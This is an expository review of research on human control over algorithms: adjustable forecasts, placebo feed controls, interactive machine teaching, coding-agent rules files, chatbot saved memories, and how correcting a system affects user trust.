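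The balance is easy to write down. Let H be people's average error when they work alone and M the model's. Let q₀ be the share who use the model when they cannot change it, q₁ the share who use it when they can, and d the amount by which their changes increase its error. If the people who newly take up the model are typical forecasters, control reduces the average error by

(q₁ − q₀)(H − M) − q₁d

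Figures from Dietvorst and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of these effects. In their third study, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people's own forecasts (H) and 18.2 for the model's (M). In their second, the share of people using the model rose from 47% to 71% when they could adjust its forecasts. Together, these figures imply that wider use reduces average error by 0.24 × 6.3, or about 1.5 percentiles. Free adjustment made the model's forecasts about 2.05 percentiles worse, which adds back 0.71 × 2.05, also about 1.5, and cancels almost all of the gain. With limited adjustment, the forecasts were no worse than the model's, so the whole gain remains. The calculation mixes two experiments and compares people who chose their own methods, but it shows how ordinary adjustments can cancel the benefit of a large rise in use. In the study of airline passengers, where people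 could change ten forecasts by any amount, use rose by 30 points and accuracy did not improve.

The first premise, that control raises use, depends on what people can choose instead of the algorithm. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland the same task of forecasting students' test results, but had them choose between the algorithm's recommendations and another person's, with no option of working alone. They matched the two sources so that they never differed by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time even when they had to submit its recommendation unchanged. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points. When people already favour an algorithm, there is less aversion for control to overcome.

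The second premise, that the algorithm is better, was true in these experiments because the researchers chose tasks and models for which it was true. If the person is better, H − M is negative, and wider use increases the average error even when nobody makes a bad adjustment. Suppose roadworks have changed a town's trade, so that café owners now miss by 12 sandwiches on average and their programs by 15. If the right to make small adjustments raises use of the programs from 47% to 71%, the average error rises from 13.4 sandwiches to 14.1, though the owners might well be happier.

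People also sometimes know things the model does not, as when the café owner knows about her coach party. The earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues cites research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors, while their small ones were unnecessary. A tight limit on the size of changes would block the useful adjustments there and allow the unnecessary ones. Allowing a few changes of any size would suit those experts better, although the same rule did not improve accuracy in the airline study.

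The evidence against the overlooked premise comes mostly from Sele and Chugunova. They randomly assigned 108 people to hand over their forecasts completely and 184 to a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement that let them change each recommendation as much as they wished. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy during the task, as is common in real decisions such as admissions. One forecast, drawn at random, determined the bonus.

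Adjustments made the final forecasts less accurate. Participants were also less likely to change recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and changed them by less when they did, whether the recommendations came from the algorithm or from a person. They stayed closer to the algorithm's recommendations than to the human ones, although the two were almost identical, and the resulting forecasts were slightly but not significantly less accurate. People who could adjust reported more confidence in their forecasts (48 out of 100) than those who could not (41).

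Sele and Chugunova provide the most direct evidence here on appropriate reliance, because they checked which recommendations people corrected. People tended to correct the wrong ones. A plausible reason is that participants had only the same nine facts as the model. The model makes its largest errors on students whose results do not match their profiles, and those forecasts look reasonable to someone who has only the profile. The student's teacher, or another overseer with a separate source of information, might do much better.

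Seeing a system's answer can weaken a person's ability to check it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in a simulated legal process with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected the participants' judgements. The right to overrule a system does little good if the system's mistake has already shaped the user's opinion.

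Sele and Chugunova note that lawmakers want human oversight to preserve agency and accountability as well as to improve accuracy. Most of their participants thought that a human should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions. A person refused a loan may reasonably want someone who can answer for the refusal, whether or not human oversight improves the average decision. But oversight can serve these purposes only if the controls work, and many controls do very little.

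### Controls that do little or nothing

Control is effective if using it changes what the system does in the way the user intends. It is only apparent if the user feels in charge but the system behaves as it would have anyway, or changes in some unrelated way. The 2-percentile adjustment gave participants slight but effective control, and they had to type out a sentence describing the limit before they started. A placebo control, by contrast, misleads users because it does not do what its label says.

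Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, used interviews and an online experiment to study placebo controls on social media. Participants browsed a Twitter feed, and some had a slider for the popularity of the posts. In the placebo version, the slider only shuffled the feed. People were more satisfied when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even when the results were random.

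Seven years later, some of the same researchers found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, showed 762 people from a random sample of American households a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working popularity slider, some a placebo slider, some a button that only swapped the first two threads, and some no setting. The 2018 experiment had found a gain in satisfaction of about 1 point on a seven-point scale. This time the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, designed to resemble the original more closely, again found a small effect.

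Hsu and colleagues designed the groups to distinguish between possible explanations. People who ignored the slider were no happier than those without one, which suggests that merely having a control did not please them. There was also little sign that the swap button helped, as it should have if clicking itself pleased people. A random order did not make the feed more enjoyable either. The small gain appeared among people who used a slider, which suggests that they expected it to improve the feed and then judged the feed accordingly. Only 28% of those with the placebo slider used it, and among them the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%.

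Commercial controls can also have a real but weak effect. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, tested YouTube's feedback buttons. About 22,700 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube either one of its own feedback signals or nothing, depending on the volunteer's group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

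The volunteers were not a random sample of YouTube's users, and a similar video is not always unwanted. Still, an 11% reduction is hard for users to notice, because they cannot see what YouTube would have recommended if they had not pressed "Not interested". A user may decide that the button works because she happens to see fewer such videos that week, or that it does nothing because one appears the next morning.

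The European Union's Digital Services Act has since made one kind of process control compulsory by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found that small changes to the design of TikTok's feed can strengthen users' sense of agency, the feeling of being in charge of what they do. Participants most liked the design that split the feed into pages, but its measured effects were subtler than those of the other designs, and the paper describes a conflict between how well a change works and how intrusive it feels. The study was about the feeling of control, so its results do not show whether users chose better videos.

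### Is a placebo control ever defensible?

Some placebo buttons have been around for decades. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago, and that an office thermostat may well be connected to nothing. The usual defence is that the button does no harm and makes waiting easier. Satisfaction is a real benefit, even when the person is mistaken about its cause.

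Defenders of placebo controls can also argue that people would agree to them. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of participants found a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. They imagine a social media user with an eating disorder who keeps asking for more dieting videos. A platform that quietly ignored those requests might be doing what the user would want on reflection. Hsu and colleagues call such cases rare and think placebo controls on social media are seldom ethical.

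One of their objections is that people use feeds for many purposes, so a company can hardly know that a fake setting serves them all. Another is that many people get their news from feeds, and a popularity slider that shuffles posts misleads them about which sources are popular. Companies can also use apparent control for their own benefit. Facebook let people restrict their data to "Friends Only" but went on sharing it with outside apps that those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

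The deception is also hard to justify in practice, because the measured gain was only 0.13 points and a company could lose its users' trust. There are honest alternatives. In medicine, placebos can help even patients who know they are taking one. The platform in the eating disorder example could tell the user that it limits dieting videos, which would protect her without a lie, although she might then look for them elsewhere.

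The case against placebo controls is even stronger for a system whose mistakes the user is supposed to catch. A pedestrian who presses a dead button still waits for the light and looks at the road, so her false belief barely changes her behavior. But suppose the tenant's mail program has a "never hide mail like this" button that does nothing. She presses it after finding the landlord's message, believes she has fixed the problem, and stops checking the junk folder.

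## Teaching a system: labels, corrections, reasons and instructions

If the tenant's "never hide mail like this" button worked, pressing it would teach the mail program, because she means it to affect future messages. Dragging the landlord's message back to the inbox is control, because it determines where one message goes. It is also teaching if she intends it as an example for the program to learn from.

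Teaching also differs from passive data collection because it is intentional. A mail program can record which messages the tenant opens and adapt accordingly, although she did not open them to teach it. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) similarly distinguishes software that learns by observing people from explicit training, in which a person sets out to teach.

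A system can learn something its user did not intend. When the café owner raises Thursday's forecast for the coach party, she means to correct only that day's number. If her program treats the change as training data, it may forecast too many sandwiches for every later Thursday.

### What each kind of lesson changes

| Form of teaching | What it changes | How long it lasts | What the user can inspect |
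|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and corrections | The numbers inside the model, when it next trains | Until later examples outweigh them or the maker replaces the model | Past labels, if the product lists them, but rarely their effect |
| Edited features or reasons | Which evidence the model uses, and how heavily | Depends on how the design combines edits with later examples | The evidence and its weight, if the model is simple enough to display |
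| An instruction in a chat | The text the model reads before it answers | Usually that conversation | The wording |
| A rules file | Text that the model reads in every session | Until someone edits the file | The wording |
| A saved memory | Text that the product adds to later conversations | Until the user or the system changes it | The saved entries, if the product shows them |

The last three forms apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Training sets such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Instructions and memories usually leave the weights alone and enter the context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how saved memories affect answers, gives the simplest arrangement as a formula:

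p = [M ‖ q]

Here M is the list of saved statements about the user, q is the new question, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and p is what the model receives. If the user deletes a statement from M, the model no longer receives it in the next conversation. A label is harder to remove because training a large model spreads the label's effect over many weights. The dependable way to remove it is to retrain the model without it.

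### Correcting the system's reasons

A label gives the right answer without the reason for it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who files a message about hockey from her colleague Bob under "sports". She hopes the program will learn from the word "hockey", but it may learn that all of Bob's messages belong under "sports". Labeling more messages from Bob would correct this, but the hockey season may be over before she has enough of them.

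In explanatory debugging, the system shows the user the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects the reasons themselves. Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype called EluciDebug that looked like a mail program and sorted messages with a simple statistical method, multinomial naive Bayes. For each word and folder, this method estimates

Pr(word | folder) = (F + p) / (the sum of F + p over all words)

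where F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The starting count p, usually 1, stops a word that has never appeared in a folder from ruling that folder out. The program multiplies these probabilities for all the words in a message, takes account of how many messages each folder holds, and picks the folder with the highest result.

Suppose the tenant's filter works this way, and "deposit" has occurred 19 times in junk and once in wanted mail. If the two folders contain about the same large number of words, the word favours junk by 20 to 2, or 10 to 1. Labelling the landlord's message as wanted lowers the ratio only to 20 to 3. The label also changes the counts for "Friday", "bank" and every other word in the message, whether or not they matter. In EluciDebug she could instead raise p for "deposit" in wanted mail from 1 to 19. The ratio would then be 20 to 20, so the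 word would no longer favour either folder. With labels alone, she would need 18 more wanted messages containing the word.

Her edit could still lose its effect as more mail arrives. After ten times as much mail, "deposit" might have occurred 190 times in junk and 10 times in wanted mail. With p fixed at 19, the ratio would be 191 to 29, and the word would again be evidence of junk by more than 6 to 1. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing p as the real counts grow. One of Kulesza and colleagues' principles is that a system should always honour feedback. They cite research in which people stopped giving feedback to learning thermostats that seemed to ignore it. They also gave EluciDebug unlimited undo, since a user's corrections can make predictions worse, and marked every message whose predicted folder had just changed.

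Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience tested the prototype. Everyone had 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. It started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available to label. Forty people saw the explanations and could edit words as well as label messages, while the other 37 could only label. The people who could edit words labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the other group. Their programs also sorted more accurately, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly filed and missed messages.

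Both scores came from programs that used a short list of words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87, because they had supplied almost four times as many labels. They never scored higher for the same number of actions. Editing reasons therefore helps most when examples or time are scarce. The editing tools may also have discouraged labelling, since three of the forty people labelled nothing.

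Afterwards, participants explained how a similar program would sort twelve short messages, and those who had used the explanations scored 52% higher. But only their test sheet listed the program's important words, which may explain part of the difference. Being able to explain a program's decisions should help people notice its mistakes, but the experiment did not measure whether participants accepted right predictions and rejected wrong ones.

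### Designing for the teacher

EluciDebug is an example of interactive machine learning. In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) compare the loop between person and model to fixing a program. The teacher inspects the model's behaviour, adds or edits knowledge such as labels and features, trains the model and tests it, much as a programmer inspects a program, edits the code, compiles it and tests it.

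They contrast this with how a company typically builds a model. Someone writes labelling guidelines and sends out perhaps 50,000 examples to be labelled. If the labels show that the guidelines were wrong, the work starts again. A machine learning expert then chooses an algorithm, engineers adjust the features, and the team tests the model on part of the live traffic. One round typically takes weeks, and the people who built the model may have left by the time it breaks. At an internal Microsoft conference in 2016, an audience member said that her worst nightmare was having a good model, needing to change it, and finding that nobody could reproduce it.

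Simard and colleagues define machine learning research as work to improve the learner through better algorithms, and machine teaching research as work to make the teacher more productive at building models. In their example, a person wants a model to recognise web pages about gardening. She labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening, then decides that they don't belong. With ordinary labels, she has to find all those pages and relabel them. If the tool had let her put botanical gardens in a subcategory of gardening, she could have moved the whole subcategory in one step. The subcategory doesn't help the algorithm, but it saves the teacher work and records her decision for colleagues.

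Simard and colleagues accept that a teaching tool that hides the algorithm will produce less accurate models than an expert who tunes the algorithm by hand. They think this tradeoff is worthwhile, like the one programmers make when they use high-level languages. They support their position mainly with anecdotes and analogies, so they do not show that subject experts can build reliable models this way.

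Ramos, Meek and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive machine teaching*, extended earlier work on machine teaching by building an integrated teaching environment and observing people without machine learning expertise use it. Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, studied teaching without software. They gave subject experts office materials and had them teach people who played the part of the learning system, so that no interface would limit what the experts could express. The experts conveyed more than labels and judged their pupils on more than the pupils' predictions. A tool that accepts only labels and reports only accuracy therefore leaves out much of what people do when they teach.

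### Why a good teacher needs so few examples

Other researchers use "machine teaching" to mean the mathematical problem of finding the best set of examples for a particular learner when the teacher already knows the answer. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a line from 0 to 1, on which every point below a cut-off is negative and every point above it is positive. The learner has to locate the cut-off to within 0.01.

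Suppose the correct cut-off is 0.30. A teacher who knows this can show a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. Any cut-off that fits both examples lies between them, so it is within 0.01 of the correct one.

A learner that chooses its own questions can start by asking about 0.5. If the answer is "positive", the cut-off must lie in the lower half, so the learner asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so after n questions its length is 1/2ⁿ. Seven questions reduce it to 1/128, or about 0.008.

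A learner that receives random examples has to wait until some of them happen to fall close to the cut-off on both sides. With n examples the average gap is about 1/n, so the learner needs on the order of a hundred. The advantage of teaching grows with the precision required:

| Who chooses the examples | To within 0.01 | To within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher who knows the cut-off | 2 | 2 |
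| The learner, by asking questions | About 7 | About 10 |
| Chance | On the order of 100 | On the order of 1,000 |

These numbers hold only if every label is right. If the teacher mistakenly labels the example at 0.29 positive, the learner will put the cut-off somewhere below 0.29 and have no other evidence to correct the mistake. A hundred random examples would contain many that conflict with a single wrong label.

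The best training examples also depend on the learning algorithm. Suppose the café owner knows that each extra degree of warmth sells two more sandwiches, and she gives a program one example of this. If the program uses ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, it learns a slope of 2. Ridge regression pulls estimates towards zero so that a little data cannot move them too far. With a pull of λ = 1, it learns (1 × 2) / (1² + 1) = 1. To teach it a slope of 2 with a one-degree example, she would have to claim four more sandwiches, since (1 × 4) / (1² + 1) = 2. She therefore needs to know which method her software uses to choose the right example, and few café owners know this.

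Zhu and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes an attack. Someone who knows how a spam filter adapts can send it messages written to move its threshold until certain junk gets through.

### How people actually teach

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people choose examples near the cut-off. They asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and marked each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up cards for the robot one at a time, using as few as they felt necessary. Participants did not know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

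Nobody began near their own boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects. When asked why, most said they wanted to start with clear examples. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. Fourteen began with one clear example each of a graspable and an ungraspable object and gradually moved towards the boundary, fourteen mostly went along the line in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. On average, they used about eight cards.

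This looks inefficient next to the two-example lesson, but it can make sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A large melon and a slightly larger pumpkin might lie on either side of the cut-off, but they also differ in colour and shape. Khan and colleagues modelled a learner that considers one feature at a time and picks at random among the rules that fit what it has seen. Let a be the position of the graspable example and b that of the ungraspable one, with the true cut-off at ½. Let c be the total difference between the two objects on all irrelevant features. After two examples, the learner's expected error rate is

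R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

If there are no irrelevant differences (c = 0), examples at 0.49 and 0.51 give an error rate of 0.5%, while examples at the two ends of the line give 25%. With c = 1, the close pair gives 49%, hardly better than guessing, and the distant pair gives 37.5%. The people in the experiment may therefore have taught sensibly for the kind of pupil they imagined. The formula covers only the first two examples, though, and does not explain why so many people moved along the line in one direction.

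People who train a system with rewards tend to praise more than they criticise. Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending her rewards between −1 and 1. The learning method treated praise and criticism as equally informative, but on average 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, before Sophie was doing much right. Some said in interviews that they believed she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that criticism may have seemed useless because it had no immediate visible effect. Work that Amershi and colleagues gathered in 2014 shows that extra praise can lead a system to avoid finishing its task.

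People also used rewards to guide Sophie's next action. The instructions described a reward as feedback on what she had done, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, presumably to get her to pick it up. Her learning method treated this as approval of the current situation. Many people later stopped attaching rewards to particular objects because they saw for themselves that it made no difference. In the end, 17 of the 18 succeeded in teaching the task.

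Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three-quarters of the session, although they had expected people to habituate to teaching and give less feedback as it went on. Participants said they gave more once they realised their feedback was helping.

Designers can respond by changing the system or by coaching the teacher. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of this line of research, reports that agents designed around these human habits learned faster. Zhu and colleagues suggest coaching the person who teaches the cut-off. The program can ask for one negative and one positive example just either side of the cut-off without having its location, because a good lesson takes that form wherever the cut-off is.

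### Rules in plain language

The three people who showed the robot only graspable objects had all been allowed to talk, and they explained in English why each object was graspable. Khan and colleagues suggest that these people felt they had already described the rule and needed no negative examples. Anyone can teach a language model this way. A single sentence can state the cut-off exactly, but the teacher has to worry about whether the system will apply it.

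Software developers have tested standing instructions most. They write them for coding agents in files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which are stored with the project's code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent adds the file's content to its prompt when a session starts and keeps it there while it works. The files last as long as the project, and anyone working on it can read them. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) points out that they have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed the rules, so a developer may not notice when it misses one.

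Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, measured how often coding agents followed one simple rule. They took 86 programming tasks from ten real projects and added a line to each project's rules file telling the agent to put a short marker comment in every function it wrote or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and ran each version three times. A session counted as compliant only if every function carried the marker.

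| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Even with the best model and wording, the agent broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions. Adding a reason tripled compliance for one model, clearly reduced it for another and made no significant difference for Claude Opus 5. A developer could not have predicted these results from the four sentences, which any colleague would take to mean the same thing.

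The strict standard makes the agents look less obedient than they would if each function were scored separately. An agent that randomly misses 5% of functions would mark all of them in only 77% of sessions with five functions. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence for each style, so some differences between styles may come from the particular sentences used. They also ran the two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with different agent software from the Claude models, which may partly explain the very low figures.

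The agent software also affects which rules reach the model, so a developer who has read the rules can still be wrong about whether the model has received a particular one. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, found several ways of loading the same kind of file. Codex joins all the files from the project's top folder down to the current one. OpenCode and Mistral Vibe add a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something inside that subfolder. Hermes uses the first file it finds, and blocks an entire file if part of it resembles an attempt to hijack the agent.

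Agents may also follow rules less reliably in longer sessions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that in McMillan's 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions, although this result was exploratory. The structure of the file made no detectable difference. The paper also describes ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. The checks also show the developer which rule the agent broke, but they work only for rules that a program can test, such as "put a marker in every function", which is easier to check than "keep the code readable".

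Researchers disagree about whether rules files improve an agent's work overall. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, some evaluations found more successful tasks or shorter running times, some found no measurable difference in correctness, and one found higher costs without a clear gain in success. *Agent READMEs* (2025) is more positive about compliance, because code added after projects adopted such files matched the written rules. That is weaker evidence than an experiment, since projects often write down conventions their code already follows.

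### Saved memories

Chatbots and personal assistants can save statements about a user and add them to later conversations, so a user who has asked for short answers doesn't have to ask again. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), agents that stored users' preferences worked better with those users over repeated sessions than agents without a memory.

Much of what these systems save, though, is information that users did not deliberately teach them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. Only 4% of the memories followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that", and ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one. The researchers found requests by searching for such words, so they may have missed some with different wording. They judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what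 the user had said. About a third of the participants had health information in their saved memories, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

ChatGPT lets users review, change and delete the memories it keeps about them, so they can inspect more than they can in a spam filter. But according to research cited in *A Life of Its Own* (2026), people often don't fully understand what such systems keep. The paper's survey of companion and assistant programs also shows that "delete" and "forget" can mean different things. Leon marks a record as deleted but removes it permanently only after a retention period. GAIA and pulse keep outdated facts alongside current ones. Ombre Brain lets unimportant memories fade, then archives them instead of erasing them.

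Predicting which memories will influence an answer is harder still. A user who says she likes blunt criticism probably means criticism of her drafts, and would not want a blunt condolence letter. *PairPref* (2026) tests this distinction with 1,227 pairs of situations in which a saved preference remains true but should affect only some answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compares ways of storing preferences about how an agent should interact with its user. Systems that searched their memory for relevant entries rarely retrieved the applicable preference when the agent had to decide. Systems that kept preferences in a file made better choices, but also applied preferences where they did not belong. A user can therefore see that her preference was saved correctly and still not know whether the assistant will ignore it or overuse it.

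Users of AI companions describe both kinds of error in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026). One said the companion brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another, who is sometimes outgoing, said it treated them as introverted in every situation, and that explicit corrections could help. A third had to correct a romantic backstory the AI had invented for a fictional character. These mistakes were easy to notice because they appeared in conversation. A wrong memory that only affects which flat an assistant recommends to the tenant may never appear in the answer, so she would have to read through her saved memories to find it.

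## How teaching a system changes the teacher's trust in it

A user who has spent a month correcting her mail filter has put work into it and seen many of its mistakes. Research on human groups suggests that she will now trust it more, but she may trust it less if she remembers its mistakes better than its successes.

### Being heard and remembering errors

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes two studies of human decision-making from the mid-1990s. Korsgaard and colleagues found that people trusted a team leader more when the leader actively considered their input, and were more confident afterwards that the team had decided correctly. Van den Bos and colleagues found that people trusted a decision procedure more, and thought it fairer, when they could contribute to it. Psychologists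 call this the voice effect. In both studies, people lost trust if the decision-maker ignored the views they had given.

The opposite prediction comes from the work of correcting. A person can pass quickly over a right output, but a wrong one costs her time and effort, so she may remember it better. Suppose a share a of the outputs are right, and each wrong one weighs as much in her memory as k right ones. Her impression of the system's accuracy is then

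a / (a + k(1 − a))

For a system that is right 80% of the time, k = 1 gives the correct figure of 80%. If k is 1.5, she will think it is right 73% of the time, and if k is 2, she will think it is right 67% of the time. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how a fairly small bias in memory could make a good system look mediocre.

### Correcting a face detector

In their 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces by hand, with errors in 18 of the photographs, but participants believed an AI system had drawn them. In each error, either something that wasn't a face had a box or a face had none.

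About half the participants had to fix the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only judged whether each result was right, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and some saw it stay at 80%.

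Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who made corrections trusted the system less, and estimated its accuracy as lower, than people who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers had expected people who made corrections to gain trust if the system improved and lose trust if it didn't. People who saw the system improve did rate it as improving, so a failure to notice the changes doesn't explain the result. The difference in trust was modest. Whether people made corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in their trust scores.

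The trust score was the average of three ratings: whether the system performed reliably, whether its outputs matched those of a highly competent person, and whether its behavior was easy to follow. The experiment did not measure appropriate reliance. Almost anyone can see whether a box contains a face, and the researchers excluded the few people who misjudged more than a quarter of either the correct or the incorrect results. The results therefore don't show how people handle errors that are hard to spot.

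The half who made corrections also spent more effort on the errors than the other half, and believed that the system was learning from their corrections. Either difference could have lowered their trust.

### Separating the work from the belief

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, report three further experiments. The first used the face detector again, with 107 participants, and the detector was 80% accurate in every round. Some participants drew corrections, and others only gave yes-or-no judgements. In each group, the researchers told some people that the system would update from their feedback between rounds, and told the rest that their answers would go to the researchers afterwards for quality control.

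Belief in the updates made no detectable difference to trust, estimated accuracy or how much people thought the system had changed. That belief was only moderate, however, as people who heard about the updates gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that the system used their feedback correctly. People who drew corrections thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who gave judgements did, although this result only just reached statistical significance. Estimates of accuracy fell between the first and last rounds across all the groups, even though actual accuracy was constant.

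In their abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues make the stronger claim that giving feedback in a task with objectively correct answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. Their new face experiment does not show this. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust. For estimated accuracy, they report p = 0.050 and treat it as not significant, though their test statistic corresponds to p of about 0.057. The experiment also could not test whether improvement makes a difference, because the system never improved. The claim rests mainly on the 2020 study.

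The new experiment is only partly a replication, because two of its four groups consist of people from 2020. One of these groups drew corrections after hearing that the system would learn from them, and the other gave judgements without hearing anything about updates. Honeycutt and colleagues recruited the other two groups later. If correcting seems to have a different effect when people expect the system to learn, this could therefore be partly due to differences between the earlier and later recruits.

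The non-significant result does not rule out a loss of trust. If correcting the system had the same effect on trust as in the 2020 study, an experiment with 107 people would have had roughly a 64% chance of detecting it. The evidence for a loss of trust is therefore one clear result from a single task and a later test that was too small to confirm or rule out the effect.

### Feedback on which words matter

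The other two experiments of 2026 used passages from history and computer science textbooks. A program classified each passage by subject and listed the five words that had influenced it most. In each of three rounds of 15 passages, it classified 80% of them correctly. The researchers had deliberately impaired it by making it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history.

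One group reviewed the program's results with no suggestion that it would change. A second corrected the program's decisions, and a third also edited its list of words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the program would learn from them, but it didn't. One experiment used online workers and showed everyone the passages in the same order, while the other used computing students and varied the order.

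| Experiment | People | Trust among those who did more corrective work | Their estimates of accuracy | Change that people saw over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower | Lower | In line with the real changes |
| Faces, 2026 | 107, some of them from 2020 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Decline, though accuracy was constant |
| Text, same order | 144 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Improvement, though accuracy was constant |
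| Text, varied order | 94 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Improvement, though accuracy was constant |

The student figure of 94 leaves out ten people who judged the program's decisions too inaccurately, but the trust test appears to include them.

In the text tasks, people perceived improvement even when they gave no feedback and heard nothing about updates, so faith in their own teaching cannot fully explain it. The order of the passages may have contributed. The round accounted for 16.6% of the variation in estimated accuracy when everyone saw the same order and 4.5% when the order varied, though the change of participants could also explain part of that drop. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually adjusted their own ideas to fit the program's reasoning. If so, some people were becoming more accepting of a program that was still wrong about one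 passage in five.

### Is it a matter of subjectivity?

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast between faces and text to subjectivity. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. But there is no single correct list of the five words that best show a passage is about history, so someone who edits the list may feel she is bringing the program closer to her own way of thinking, which people tend to like.

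This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it, as Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge. The face task used 90 photographs and took about 11 minutes, while the text tasks used 45 passages and took 19 and 24 minutes on average. Only the text program gave reasons for its decisions. The contrast in trust is also weaker than the abstract suggests, since none of the three 2026 experiments found a significant effect on trust.

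Memory could explain the contrast even if subjectivity played no part. In the face task, only errors required extra work. With text passages, a person could also improve the word list for a passage that the program had classified correctly, so her effort did not go only to its mistakes. This would move k in the formula above closer to 1.

Another possibility is that people react to errors they can see at once. Honeycutt and colleagues count the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people preferred forecasts they could adjust, among the studies with more subjective feedback. But those participants were forecasting students' percentiles on a maths test, which are facts. They could not see, while adjusting a forecast, whether it was wrong.

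A cleaner test would give two groups the same photographs and drawing tool. One group would correct boxes around faces, and the other would correct boxes around the part of each picture most worth looking at. If only the first group lost trust, the material or the effort would be unlikely to explain the difference.

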